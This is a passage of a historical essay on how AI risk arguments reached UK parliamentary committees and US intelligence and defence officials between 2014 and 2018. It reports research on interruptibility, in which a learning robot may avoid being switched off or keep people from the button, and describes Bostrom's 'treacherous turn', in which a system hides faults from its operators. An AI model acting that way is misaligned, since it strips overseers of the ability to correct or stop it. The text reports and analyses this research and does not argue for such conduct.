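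The Conservative MP Chris Green came closest to the central issue when he said that people would in future want "a value alignment in some way" between machines and human moral codes, and asked how to design it. Cotton-Barratt replied that many of those concerned about the long term were working on this question, but were still drawing up research agendas. At the end of the hearing, Cotton-Barratt said that making machines act in line with human interests might turn out to be easy or hard, that reasonable people held both views, and that nobody should assume it would be easy. He asked the government to support academic research on the subject or to study it internally.

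MPs in 2016 were much readier to discuss the subject than peers had been two years earlier. At the Lords hearing in July 2014, one peer raised superintelligence and then turned to jobs. In 2016 at least four MPs asked about loss of control, though they often joked about it. Between them they mentioned *Terminator*, *Star Trek*, *Demolition Man* and *Captain America: Civil War*.

### Who Cotton-Barratt was

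The committee listed its witness as "Dr Owen Cotton-Barratt, Research Fellow, Future of Humanity Institute". His Oxford doctorate was in pure mathematics, so he had less standing in AI than Jennings or Muggleton. He had come to the subject through effective altruism. He worked on the Global Priorities Project and, with Bostrom and others, co-wrote the brief about unprecedented technological risks that circulated in Whitehall in 2014. In this report's terms he was community-trained, with an academic title and a post at Oxford.

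The transcript suggests why the committee chose him. Under "Written evidence from witnesses" it lists the joint submission from FHI, CSER, the Global Priorities Project and FLI, so he in effect spoke for that submission. The committee called only 12 people, and an Oxford research fellow representing four institutes was an easy choice for a panel on ethics.

Unlike Bostrom, a well-known professor who spoke at an inquiry into skills in 2014, Cotton-Barratt was a little-known researcher whom the committee invited as a representative of the Future of Humanity Institute, and MPs asked him about AI risk directly. The chair's questions came from Musk and Hawking, who were not present. Cotton-Barratt had learned the subject in the community that first worked on it, and his university post made him acceptable as a witness.

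### DeepMind and the off switch

On 6 June, Blackwood and two other members of the committee visited DeepMind in London, where they met two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. They discussed AlphaGo, hospital data, ethics and safety. The committee's note of the visit mentions "safe exploration", one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which came out two weeks later.

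That same month the BBC reported that DeepMind and Oxford academics were developing a "kill switch" for AI. The Oxford academic was Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. When the MPs' report came out, the institute noted that he had written the paper on interruptibility with Laurent Orseau as part of the institute's work with DeepMind.

The paper is mainly about what a machine learns from being switched off. Armstrong and Orseau imagined a robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person stops the robot and carries it in. Because the robot learns from its rewards and loses the reward for every trip that someone cuts short, it may learn that going outside earns less and stay indoors even in good weather. A more capable robot might learn that it earns more if it keeps people away from the button. This is Bostrom's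 point about self-preservation, and the behavior requires only a record of which actions earned the most reward.

Armstrong and Orseau proposed making the system learn as if the interruptions were not part of its task, so that it has no reason to avoid them. They proved that Q-learning, a widely used learning method, already has this property, because it judges each action by the best outcome that could follow rather than by what actually followed. A closely related method needed only a small change. The proofs assume a learner that can try every action repeatedly, which nobody would allow a dangerous machine to do, so Armstrong and Orseau solved only a simple version of the problem.

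### What the MPs wrote

Blackwood left the chair in July, and Tania Mathias led the committee while it finished the report. Five members approved all 99 paragraphs on 13 September. Blackwood, Dowd and Stringer, who had asked some of the sharpest questions about control, were not among them. The committee published the report on 12 October, the same day the White House published its own.

The introduction has one paragraph on general AI. MPs wrote that it did not yet exist and that people disagreed about when it would, or whether it could. They then quoted the article by Hawking and his co-authors, which warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake ever". The MPs did not include the survey figures that Cotton-Barratt had reported.

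In its report, the committee used a working definition of AI as software that "specializes in a single area or task", which would exclude AGI. The wording came from *Artificial Intelligence in the UK* (Karran, 2016), a submission for a small futurist think tank called Transpolitica. The committee's successors reused most of it in 2018 but left out the part about a single task.

Four paragraphs of the MPs' report dealt with how to check that AI systems do what their makers intend. The last described the work on interruptibility and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in one sentence each. The MPs credited the first to DeepMind and "academics at the University of Oxford", without naming FHI, and the second to researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They did not say why a system might try to avoid an interruption, and they made no recommendation about either piece of research. They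 also did not quote the paper's five problems in full, as the White House had.

The report cites Cotton-Barratt several times, mostly on subjects that were not his main concern. MPs quoted him on AlphaGo, the need for "meaningful transparency", and the benefits and privacy risks of AI in hospitals, although he had told them in the hearing that he did not know the details of the hospital case. They also drew on a separate written note in which he advised that AI researchers, social scientists, ethicists, industry and ministries should all help to shape the rules. The chapter on ethics and law leaves out his advice that rules should survive radical improvements, his statement that too few people were working on verification, and his answer on value alignment.

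The rest of that chapter covers biased training data, privacy, liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons and public trust. Other chapters deal with jobs, skills and the robotics industry. The committee criticised the government most sharply for having no strategy for skills or investment. Witnesses were divided on regulation. Innovate UK wanted new legal and regulatory frameworks for autonomous systems, and ABB Robotics complained that standards and laws were falling behind the technology, but Buckingham warned against too much red tape too early. The MPs concluded that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations", but wanted close scrutiny to start at once.

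### Where the proposed Commission came from

The recommendation most relevant to AI risk was to establish a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would examine the social, ethical and legal implications of "recent and potential developments in AI", draw up principles, and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression".

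The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) wrote in its account of the report that MPs had drawn on Cotton-Barratt's evidence to recommend the Commission. This is partly true. The MPs cited him for the claim that Britain led the world in studying the implications of AI, with FHI and CSER as the examples, and cited the joint submission for the Warnock model. The joint submission had asked for a commission, but Cotton-Barratt, its spokesman, did not press for one at the hearing. When the MP Matt Warman asked him whether the country needed a council for AI ethics, given that the government was already setting up one for data science, he replied that data-science ethics might be "about the right level of foundation for it now", and that people might need to look again in a few years.

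The idea had other sources. In February 2016 Geoff Mulgan, who ran the innovation charity Nesta, had called for a Machine Intelligence Commission in a talk at the Alan Turing Institute. He argued that the public would trust the technology only if an institution could inspect it, and he too drew on the history of regulating human fertilisation. Jennings also recommended the Warnock model to MPs, and contrasted it with the failure to involve the public early in decisions about genetically modified crops.

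| Proposal | Form | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nesta, February 2016 | Machine Intelligence Commission, with powers like those of the former Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution | Public trust in data and machine learning |
| Price, April 2016 | Permanent body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser | Monitoring the long-term future of AI |
| FHI, CSER, Global Priorities Project and FLI, 2016 | Commission modelled on Warnock's inquiry | Applying British expertise on the implications of AI |
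| Science and Technology Committee, October 2016 | Standing commission at the Alan Turing Institute | Ethical, legal and social questions, and advice on limits |

The committee had already recommended a Council of Data Ethics in an earlier report on big data, and the government had agreed to put it at the Turing Institute. The MPs wanted the new Commission to work closely with the Council. They would probably have proposed something like the Commission even without the AI risk organisations.

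The phrase "limits to its progression" is the best evidence that AI risk had some influence. Biased data and unclear liability call for rules on how people use AI rather than limits on how far it advances. The MPs did not explain the phrase, which may reflect worry about very capable systems or only about autonomous weapons. They also left out an explicit duty to look at the long term, which Price had considered essential, so the commission they described could have spent all its time on bias and driverless cars.

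The committee's press notice, reproduced in WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot*, listed transparency, privacy and safety as the ethical issues. Newspaper readers could easily have got a different impression. In the *Independent*, *Government is completely unprepared for the coming robot takeover, MPs warn* (Griffin, 2016) described the Commission as a body that would stop AI "from destroying our lives".

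### The government's reply

The Turing Institute responded first. On 21 October its chief executive, Sir Alan Wilson, wrote to the committee's new chair, Stephen Metcalfe, that the institute would "very much welcome the opportunity to lead the creation of the Commission" if the recommendation went ahead. Metcalfe answered that he was pleased it was ready to do so. Ministers had not yet replied, and the select committee was not part of the government, although Tech Monitor reported the exchange as an agreement to work with the government.

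Early signs suggested that they would not take up the idea. On the day the report came out, the Royal Society (2016) pointed to a review of how to govern data and machine learning that it was already carrying out with the British Academy, the national body for the humanities and social sciences. In a letter of 30 November, the prime minister, Theresa May, summed up the MPs' report as a case for better coordination, a government strategy and more scientific and technical skills (10 Downing Street, 2016). Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* records that ministers also cited the academies' review in answer to a parliamentary question about whether the White House's recommendations applied to Britain.

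The government published its reply on 16 January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. It came three months after the report, instead of the conventional two. In place of a commission, ministers again pointed to the work of the Royal Society and the British Academy. The professors leading that work, Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, welcomed the government's "signal that it will draw on expertise" to find the best principles and regulation (Royal Society, 2017).

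In its reply, the government treated a review of data governance as a substitute for a permanent body on AI. The academies could say how organisations should handle patients' records, but nobody had asked them to monitor progress towards AGI or to advise on limits. In 2018, the next Science and Technology Committee found that their report, published in June 2017, set out important principles on data protection but did not deal with algorithms more generally.

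In November 2017 the government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, with £9 million, to advise it on "ethical, safe and innovative uses of data including AI". In May 2018 MPs on the new committee welcomed the centre but noted that their predecessors had called for an oversight body more than two years earlier. They wanted the centre to focus on bias, accountability and transparency in the algorithms that organisations were already using.

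## Officials in US intelligence and defence, 2015–2018

Jason Matheny worked inside government, whereas Cotton-Barratt had needed a committee's invitation to speak to MPs. From 2015 to 2018 Matheny directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds long-range research for the US intelligence agencies. He had worked on the risk of human extinction before he entered government.

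### Two versions of a biography

Matheny had been interested in the subject since at least 2007, when the journal *Risk Analysis* published his paper *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*. He argued that reducing even a very small risk of extinction could be worth a great deal, because the loss would include everyone who might have lived afterwards. He used an asteroid strike, not AI, as his worked example.

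According to the Future of Humanity Institute, he was a research associate there from 2009 to 2010. The title did not necessarily mean a full-time job, since Robin Hanson held it while teaching economics in Virginia.

Jason Matheny's official biographies leave out the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). One from about 2015, published by Government Executive, lists Oxford University among his former employers, along with the World Bank, Princeton and a biosecurity centre. U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) also mentions Oxford but not FHI. The organisers of a 2016 effective altruism conference in San Francisco, where Matheny spoke, introduced him as a former member of FHI whose work there "focused on existential risk". Both descriptions are accurate, and he made no secret of the connection, since he spoke at the conference while he was running IARPA. But a congressional aide who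 read only the official biographies would not have learned what he had studied at Oxford.

Matheny had a doctorate in applied economics and a master's degree in public health from Johns Hopkins, an MBA from Duke, and papers in *Nature* and other journals, but no degree in computer science. He joined IARPA as a programme manager and held two more posts before becoming director. In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023), he said that the agency looks for programme managers with technical knowledge, creativity and a tolerance for risk. Candidates have to propose a research programme and defend it through several rounds of review.

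Matheny was best known at IARPA for his work on forecasting. He had read the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that people's predictions of world events were often little better than chance, and thought the government was neglecting a problem it could do something about. IARPA set up tournaments in which competing methods predicted real events. The most reliable method was to find people who were consistently accurate and average their forecasts. According to Matheny, this works because each judgement combines the truth with random error and systematic bias. Averaging many judgements cancels much of the random error and, if the forecasters think differently enough, some of the bias.

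Many rationalists were also interested in better forecasts, but intelligence agencies had their own reasons to want them. Matheny's degrees and his record inside IARPA are enough to explain his promotion. He was also community-trained, but only in a loose sense, because he had published on extinction before he spent time at FHI.

No other senior US official of these years is known to have worked for one of the AI risk organisations. Some defence officials thought about the long-term effects of AI without such a background. Matthew Daniels gave a talk at Stanford, *Machine intelligence and national security*, on how AI might change armed conflict. He had a doctorate in engineering and worked for the Office of the Secretary of Defense and NASA, but had no known tie to the AI risk community. Other officials may have had ties that went unnoticed, since even Matheny's official biographies omit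 his.

### What an insider could change

IARPA, like its military counterpart DARPA, judges proposals with a standard list of questions, such as what the researchers are trying to do, what it will cost and who will care if they succeed. Matheny thought the list ignored how rivals would respond to a new technology. As he told Statecraft, his agency added questions of its own, including these:

- How long would a major rival, or a well-funded terrorist group, need to turn the technology into a weapon?
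- If someone leaked, stole or copied it, would the United States regret having developed it?
- How might foreign intelligence services misinterpret the programme?
- Can researchers develop defences before the offensive uses, or at the same time?
- What would make the technology harder to steal, copy or mass-produce?

He advised officials to assume at least a 10% chance that someone would steal even a highly classified technology. He also called the aim of favouring defensive inventions "differential technology development". Bostrom had introduced nearly the same term years earlier for the idea of speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones.

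These questions made a concern familiar at FHI part of a government agency's routine, without a hearing or a published recommendation. But they mostly deal with theft and misuse by people. A research team could answer all of them without considering whether a machine might pursue the wrong goal or resist correction. Their effect is also hard to judge, because IARPA is not known to have turned down any AI programme because of the answers.

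Matheny came closer to discussing AI risk at a Harvard forum held after Vladimir Putin said in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The moderator, Eric Rosenbach, a former Pentagon chief of staff, asked whether Putin, Musk or Zuckerberg was right about AI. Matheny asked for a fourth option. The Belfer Center's *The Public Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* records him saying he worried less about the machines in the *Terminator* films than about "digital Flubber", a reference to the rubbery substance that bounces out of control in a Disney comedy. He meant machines that do the wrong thing because programmers specified their task badly or their sensors gave them bad data.

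The first of these is one step in Bostrom's argument, but it does not involve superintelligence. Matheny's examples were trading programs and power grids that had already run out of control, which an audience interested in public policy could accept without taking a view on AGI. He also warned about automation in Russia's system for launching nuclear weapons. He said that in past false alarms a person had looked at the data and realised the attack was not real, and he wanted to make sure a person always could. That safeguard works best when the machine is mistaken, and is weaker against the treacherous turn, in which a capable system might give its operators no reason for suspicion.

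Matheny's agency, IARPA, also funded work to improve AI. One programme used the skyline, plants and buildings in a photograph to identify where it had been taken, and another adapted speech recognition to a new language in about a week instead of nine to twelve months. A third studied animal brains to find out how machines might learn from fewer examples. IARPA also funded research on making machine learning reliable, but Matheny described this mainly as protection against human error, false data and deliberate attack. He knew Bostrom's argument against faster progress, yet his job was to give American intelligence an advantage, and in public he did not ask anyone to slow down.

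Matheny could also influence policy through the 2016 federal research plan. He told the Harvard audience that he co-wrote it, and CSET, a Georgetown University think tank he founded in 2019, credits him with co-leading it. His role may help explain why the plan covered the long-term safety problems that MIRI and FHI studied, though officials from several agencies worked on it and nobody has identified who wrote that passage. He said the plan was still guiding agencies' investments under the Trump administration. In 2018 he joined a new White House committee on AI.

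FHI benefited from having a former associate, Matheny, in charge of IARPA. When he visited as director to discuss AI safety, biosecurity and existential risk policy, the institute reported that it had been advising IARPA on existential risk "for some time". Its researchers now had a contact who already understood the basic argument and had a research budget.

### The Harvard study

In July 2017 Harvard's Belfer Center, which studies international security, published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a study by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan on Matheny's behalf. They examined how the US government had handled four earlier technologies with military uses: nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. They looked for lessons that would help keep America's technological lead, support peaceful and commercial uses, and reduce the risk of catastrophe.

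Allen and Chan concluded that further progress in AI could change national security at least as much as any of the four. They expected it to affect military power, information and the economy. For example, commercial delivery drones might let small states or terrorists make precise long-range attacks that previously only great powers could make, and convincing forgeries might make it hard to trust recordings. Most of their examples required only improved versions of existing AI.

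Allen and Chan found that in all four cases, safety improved once the government created an organisation responsible for it and gave it money, skilled staff and enough authority to win arguments with other officials. They recommended doing the same for AI. This was more specific than the White House's recommendation on safety engineering, which had left the work to the professions.

Their method suits accidents and arms races, because the earlier technologies had produced both. It is less informative about losing control of a machine that plans. The closest of their cases is an engineered virus, which can spread after its makers lose control of it but does not anticipate what people will do to stop it. The goals can also conflict, since a government determined to keep its lead may be reluctant to delay a system for more safety tests, especially if it thinks a rival will not wait.

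### JASON and the "existential threat"

Six months earlier, the Pentagon had received much more sceptical advice from JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the US government, often on secret subjects. In January 2017 JASON completed a study of both AI and AGI for the assistant secretary of defence for research and engineering.

The department wanted advice on AI because it regarded the technology as essential to its "Third Offset Strategy", a plan to keep a technological advantage over rivals of similar strength. Its reason for also asking about AGI is less certain. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who first reported on the study, told Motherboard that JASON reports give Pentagon officials a "reality check". Musk had been calling AI humanity's biggest existential threat, and critics were accusing the department of building killer robots, so officials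 may have wanted to know whether the two concerns were related.

According to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, JASON quoted Musk's warning and replied that such fears came from "dire predictions about one small area of research within AI", namely artificial general intelligence (AGI). JASON acknowledged that AGI would matter to the department if it advanced significantly. But it saw "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI to match the one in AI, as ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity* reported. It did not consider even AlphaGo's victory at Go a breakthrough towards general intelligence. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* advised the department to keep its spending on AGI "modest" and to put far more into AI that helps people do their jobs.

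JASON also objected to the word "autonomy". A weapon may be autonomous in the sense that it follows complicated rules without a person steering it. JASON distinguished this from autonomy in the sense of AGI, which it described as the ability to set independent goals. It wrote that existing weapons were "not even a small step" towards the second kind (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2017).

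That was a fair correction to newspaper stories about killer robots, but it does not answer Bostrom's argument, because his paperclip machine never chooses its own goal. The US Chamber of Commerce had made a similar mistake in its comments to the White House.

JASON's other main argument was that AGI was a small field making little progress. Here JASON assumed that general abilities would come from the researchers who called their work AGI. The general-purpose language models of the 2020s instead came from deep learning, which JASON had identified as one of the fastest-moving parts of ordinary AI. Its members had noticed that successes in AI kept moving the boundary between AI and AGI. They took this as a reason to treat AGI as a distant hope, though it could equally have been a reason to watch deep learning for signs of generality.

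JASON disagreed with people worried about AGI, but its view of how hard AI is to control was closer to theirs. It called deep neural networks "almost unknowably intricate" and warned that people had little intuition for how they fail. It doubted that engineers could verify such systems with existing methods, and considered this a possible obstacle to using them in weapons. Jennings and Nelson had told MPs much the same thing in 2016. JASON wanted the department to help build an AI engineering discipline that would make systems more reliable and easier to correct, which people worried about AGI could also support.

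Some headlines overstated the evidence. JASON's briefings were unclassified and came largely from academics, and none covered the department's own development programmes. Max Tegmark agreed with JASON that an existential threat was unlikely in the near term, but he wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson said that officials read all JASON reports and consider them carefully, but that does not show whether this one changed any spending.

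### A commission from Congress

By 2018, competition with other countries had brought AI much more attention in Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) points to China's July 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, Putin's remark less than two months later, and the US defence strategy of January 2018, which named AI as a key technology. The Aspen Institute (2018) published a volume on technology and national security, with an introduction by former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and two other foreign policy veterans. Matheny wrote the first chapter and Jack Clark of OpenAI the second.

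In August 2018 Congress used the annual defence authorisation act to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. According to Defense Media Network, the commission's task was to advise on what advances in AI mean for national security, as part of the American response to Russia and China. FHI and its partners had also asked MPs for an official commission on AI, but their model was Warnock's inquiry.

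Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the 15 members, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice-chair. Executives from Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft were also members. Two members, Eric Horvitz and Andrew Moore, had spoken at the White House's Pittsburgh workshop on safety and control. Matheny was the only member who had worked at FHI, but his three years as director of IARPA were enough to qualify him.

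## The House of Lords committee and the all-party groups, 2017–2018

### A group for future generations

In 2017 a group of Cambridge University students set up the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations with help from researchers at CSER. Unlike Matheny, who could raise AI risk from inside the US government, the students had no official posts, so they used an informal route into the British Parliament. They wanted MPs and peers to take account of people not yet born, who cannot vote.

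The students needed parliamentarians who would lend their names and time, and Martin Rees was well suited to the role. As a peer, he could chair a meeting in Parliament. He was an eminent scientist, though not in AI, and as a co-founder of CSER he knew the arguments about catastrophic risk and the people who made them. The group had no official powers, but it could choose who spoke at its meetings.

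The APPG for Future Generations held its second meeting on 19 July 2017 jointly with the APPG on AI, a separate body, on the question "How do we make AI safe for humans?" The group's *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* summarises the discussion. Rees, who chaired the meeting, asked the audience to imagine how people in the 22nd century would look back on AI, since some of those present might live that long. The four speakers then disagreed about how far AI would advance.

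### Two sceptics and Bostrom

Ed Felten, who had led the White House's work on AI the year before and was now back at Princeton, spoke first. He expected engineers to keep building narrow systems, each good at one kind of task, such as driving or chess. He thought progress would be fairly steady, with no intelligence explosion in which machines rapidly design ever better machines, and that people would still coordinate the systems and invent new ones. He predicted a series of small shocks as machines took over more kinds of work, and thought society could learn from each before the problems grew.

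He told policymakers that machines would not seize control and advised them to worry instead about how people might build and use them. He warned that people might lose control by building systems too complex and interconnected to understand or secure. They might also use machines to attack one another, or build them for surveillance and social control.

Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath who also worked at the Princeton centre that Felten directed, did not share his view that AI would stay narrow. She doubted an intelligence explosion because computation takes time, space and energy, which limits what any system can do. Her main worry was inequality, since AI would make one person's skills easier to replace with another's. She also wanted companies to remain liable for their AI products, even those whose behaviour they could not predict, because she argued that courts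 can punish people but not machines.

Bostrom replied that there was a very real chance of AGI within a few decades, and that even people who thought it unlikely should not ignore the danger. He pointed to deep learning, in which a program learns from raw data. Programmers no longer had to break a problem into parts and write rules for each, so the method could handle a much wider range of problems.

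He then named three challenges. The first was control. If developers could not make sure that ever more powerful systems did what they intended, he thought it virtually certain that the systems would sooner or later harm humanity. The second was coordination between countries and companies, because an arms race in AI could be as frightening as earlier ones. The third was the treatment of digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have interests of their own. Many people accept that a laboratory mouse can suffer, but nobody had criteria for deciding when a machine's interests should count.

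Felten and Bostrom both feared that people would lose control of what they had built, but they disagreed about whether people could learn from smaller failures first. Felten's approach works if failures start small and are visible to everyone, but works badly if a system can hide a fault until it is powerful, as in Bostrom's "treacherous turn". Bostrom's argument depended on AI becoming general, and in 2017 he could offer only early signs that it would. The language models of the 2020s have borne out his forecast on that point better than Felten's, but they do not settle whether such systems will escape human control.

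Bryson's physical limits are real, and they make an overnight intelligence explosion less likely, because new chips and power stations take time to build. But they do not show that AI's limit is near human ability.

### What a government could regulate

Shahar Avin of CSER spoke last. He thought AI posed many risks, some near and some distant, some from the technology itself and some from the people using it. He divided the task of governing it into four parts:

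- **Algorithms.** Ideas spread easily, so rules on the software itself were unlikely to work.
- **Hardware.** Some countries had far more computing power than others, which made it easier to regulate. But governments knew very little about what anyone was using a particular machine for.
- **Data.** Modern systems could not work without it, and politicians were already debating how to regulate it, though few people thought governments were doing it well.
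- **Talent.** Governments already influenced how people trained and where they worked. In AI, they treated this as a matter of economic growth and paid little attention to risk.

When Bowerman's group met officials in 2014, it struggled to tell them what to do. Avin did not propose a particular rule, but he showed officials where one might work, and his distinction between software and hardware was practical enough for a civil servant to use.

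The speakers were less independent than their job titles suggested. Felten and Bryson shared a research centre, and Rees and Avin both belonged to CSER, which had worked closely with Bostrom's institute from the start. Still, the organisers had given half the panel to people who doubted the more dramatic predictions, so parliamentarians heard both sides.

The meeting brought researchers on AI risk together with the APPG on AI, whose co-chair, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones, had just taken charge of an official inquiry. No government decision is known to have resulted from the meeting.

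### The Lords inquiry

On 29 June 2017 the House of Lords had appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to study the economic, ethical and social implications of the technology. Clement-Jones chaired it, and another member, the Bishop of Oxford, was treasurer of the APPG on AI. The committee published its call for evidence on 19 July, the day of the APPG meeting. It received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses.

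Michael Wooldridge, the head of computer science at Oxford, was one of the first three witnesses. In *Mike Wooldridge speaks on AI at The House of Lords*, he wrote that the committee had called him on the basis of his written evidence, and that "dire predictions" in the press by high-profile commentators had done as much as technical progress to interest people in AI. He thought the warnings were overblown, and he wanted to share his enthusiasm for the subject and "dispel some of the crazier ideas circulating".

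Most of those who wrote to the committee never gave oral evidence. A professor with 25 years in AI research was much more likely to do so than an unknown author making the same points.

### Three professors, 10 October 2017

Wooldridge appeared with Bostrom and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton who was co-chairing a review of AI for the government. Bostrom had last appeared before a Lords committee in 2014, at an inquiry into digital skills. This inquiry was about AI, and at least two of the peers knew his views. Viscount Ridley declared that he had been to Mexico the year before to debate with Bostrom, and Lord Giddens had asked him about *Superintelligence* at the 2014 hearing.

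But the transcript in the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* shows that Bostrom did not mention human extinction or machines escaping control. Clement-Jones began by asking about the biggest opportunities and risks of the coming decade. Bostrom talked about brain research, better search engines, self-driving cars, surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hall remarked that most of his examples were "pretty negative" and spoke about health benefits, although she also wanted the country to deal with biased data and job losses. Wooldridge stressed new products and Britain's strong position.

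Ridley then raised the claim in Wooldridge's written evidence that there had been essentially no progress in general AI. Wooldridge explained that by general AI he meant "the dream of conscious machines". He said all the real progress of the past decade had been on narrow tasks for which researchers had plenty of data. General AI was not in sight, he said, but that did not make it impossible.

Wooldridge's definition left out the kind of machine that worried Bostrom, which need not be conscious. Nobody at the hearing distinguished between conscious machines and capable ones. Wooldridge may well have been right that conscious machines were nowhere near, but this was weak evidence about when capable ones would arrive.

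Giddens wondered whether general AI was impossible in principle. He cited the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. People outside the room would think the person understood the language. Giddens doubted that a computer could grasp meaning without living in the world as people do.

Bostrom used the example of an apple to answer the claim that machines can only shuffle symbols. In older AI, the letter A might stand for "apple", but the program could not have recognised one. Newer systems learn what an apple looks like from many pictures, and a robot could also learn to handle one, so the symbol is connected to real apples. This was a good reply, but Bostrom did not explain why a machine with general abilities might be dangerous, and none of the peers asked him to.

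The Bishop of Oxford asked whether AI needed regulation, now or within ten years. Wooldridge opposed a general AI law and preferred to examine particular areas, such as health care and data protection. Bostrom agreed. Hall did not call for a law either, but wanted companies to be accountable for their algorithms and mentioned proposals for a body to oversee the use of data.

Bostrom came closest to his usual subject when he referred to "more radical visions of what will happen if one really succeeds". He thought it might not be too early to commit to developing AI for the benefit of all humanity, rather than for one company or country. He added that he was not proposing a law for the following year.

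Ridley found a similar idea in the written evidence from Bostrom's institute, which urged the government to commit to AI research for the common good. He compared this to the Warnock report on fertility treatment and asked whether Britain could gain an advantage by settling the ethics early. "Not exactly," said Bostrom. He did not think anyone could work out all the ethics of AI in advance, although his institute had joined others in 2016 in asking MPs for a commission modelled on Warnock's. He suggested that Britain could still attract talented researchers who wanted to work for responsible employers.

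That afternoon, Wooldridge described a cheap drone carrying explosives, a camera and a tiny computer, which would fly around London until it recognised a human being and then blow itself up. He said a smart master's student could already write the software, and he wanted countries to cooperate over such weapons, as they had over landmines.

At the end, Clement-Jones asked what was the most important thing to do. Wooldridge wanted advanced training and support for start-ups. Hall hoped her review would begin a national strategy. Bostrom recommended looking at Canada's strategy, making government data easier to use responsibly, and taking the lead in "the moral space" with a long-term vision of AI for the public good.

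The committee thus heard much less about AI risk from Bostrom, the best-known advocate for taking it seriously, than the APPG audience had in July. This was partly because of the questions. The APPG had asked how to keep people safe from AI, while most of the committee's questions were about the next few years, and the witnesses had seen them beforehand. Bostrom could have raised the risk when the bishop asked about ethics, but he talked about shared benefits instead. He may have judged that politicians would accept that idea more readily than a warning about extinction. As a result, peers had no reason to ask Wooldridge how his view of general AI differed from Bostrom's.

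### Written evidence and a visit to Cambridge

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge was more direct in its *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Simon Beard wrote it with help from Avin, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. He began with who would share in the benefits of AI, then turned to the possibility that future advances would pose a catastrophic risk, and ended with how governments might reduce that risk or make it worse. The committee had not asked about catastrophe, so he raised the subject in his answer to a question about ethics.

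CSER's sister organisation, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, sent a separate submission, written mainly by its executive director, Stephen Cave. Its academic director, Huw Price, had helped to found CSER, and CSER staff contributed to its evidence, so the committee received two Cambridge submissions from overlapping groups of people. Bostrom's institute also warned that criminals could use AI for "spear phishing", which means writing a fraudulent email to deceive one particular person. AI would let them target far more people at little extra cost.

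The committee did not call anyone from either Cambridge centre to a formal hearing, but six of its members visited the Leverhulme Centre on 16 November 2017. The visit gave the researchers time with the peers, which few of those who had written to the committee received. Sarah Dillon, a researcher there who studied stories about AI, told the visitors that the real problem was incompetent machines, or ones whose values did not match society's closely enough. She rejected the idea that the problem was malevolent machines, which was the version of AI risk that Wooldridge and many journalists were attacking.

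Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin and their colleague Martina Kunz focused on the possible misuse of AI by people and the danger of an arms race or a new Cold War. They wanted countries to collaborate but were not optimistic about international restrictions. Researchers at the centre also suggested that about 1% of research on uses of AI with a high risk of misuse should remain unpublished. This was a bold suggestion because even large companies in the field published much of their work.

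### "Far more mundane"

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its report, *AI in the UK*, on 16 April 2018. In the summary, the peers wrote that they had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real opportunities and risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". They thought many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality".

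Near the start of its report, the committee explained that "AI" would mean narrow AI unless stated otherwise, because narrow systems had made so much progress and would probably affect people most. It wrote that there had been "little to no progress" towards AGI, citing Wooldridge's written evidence. Later it reported the view of several witnesses that films and sensational journalism had made the public too afraid of AI, and that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from immediate threats and towards a remote one.

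Some of these witnesses also feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. The peers had a further reason for caution, because AI researchers had twice promised more than they could deliver and lost support. The committee thought that this time interest would probably last even after the excitement faded.

These are reasonable grounds for spending most of a nine-month inquiry on data, jobs and health care, where the government had decisions to make. They much less clearly justify a judgement about where the real risks lie. If a report sets AGI aside at the start, its conclusion that the real risks are mundane partly results from that choice. Wooldridge's evidence covered the progress researchers had made so far, not how dangerous AGI would be, and he had told the committee that AGI was not impossible.

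The committee also had contrary evidence. Peers visited DeepMind, a leading laboratory, in September 2017, and according to their note of the visit, the company aimed to build the first general-purpose learning machine, able to adapt to any task. Staff told them that nobody could fully comprehend what future systems would be able to do. DeepMind's ambition to build AGI did not prove that it would succeed, but the peers did not explain why they gave more weight to one professor's assessment.

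The argument about distraction has a similar weakness. A problem that takes decades to solve may need work long before it becomes urgent, even though distant problems can take up too much of ministers' limited time. Price had made the case for early work to MPs in 2016, when he asked for a body that would look only at the long term. In 2018 the Lords listed tasks for the government's new AI organisations but did not include watching for signs of AGI, which the White House had recommended two years earlier.

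The committee dismissed superintelligence too quickly, mainly because it treated a lack of recent progress as a reason not to prepare. Bostrom shares some of the responsibility, because he sat beside Wooldridge and didn't challenge him on this point.

### What the committee recommended

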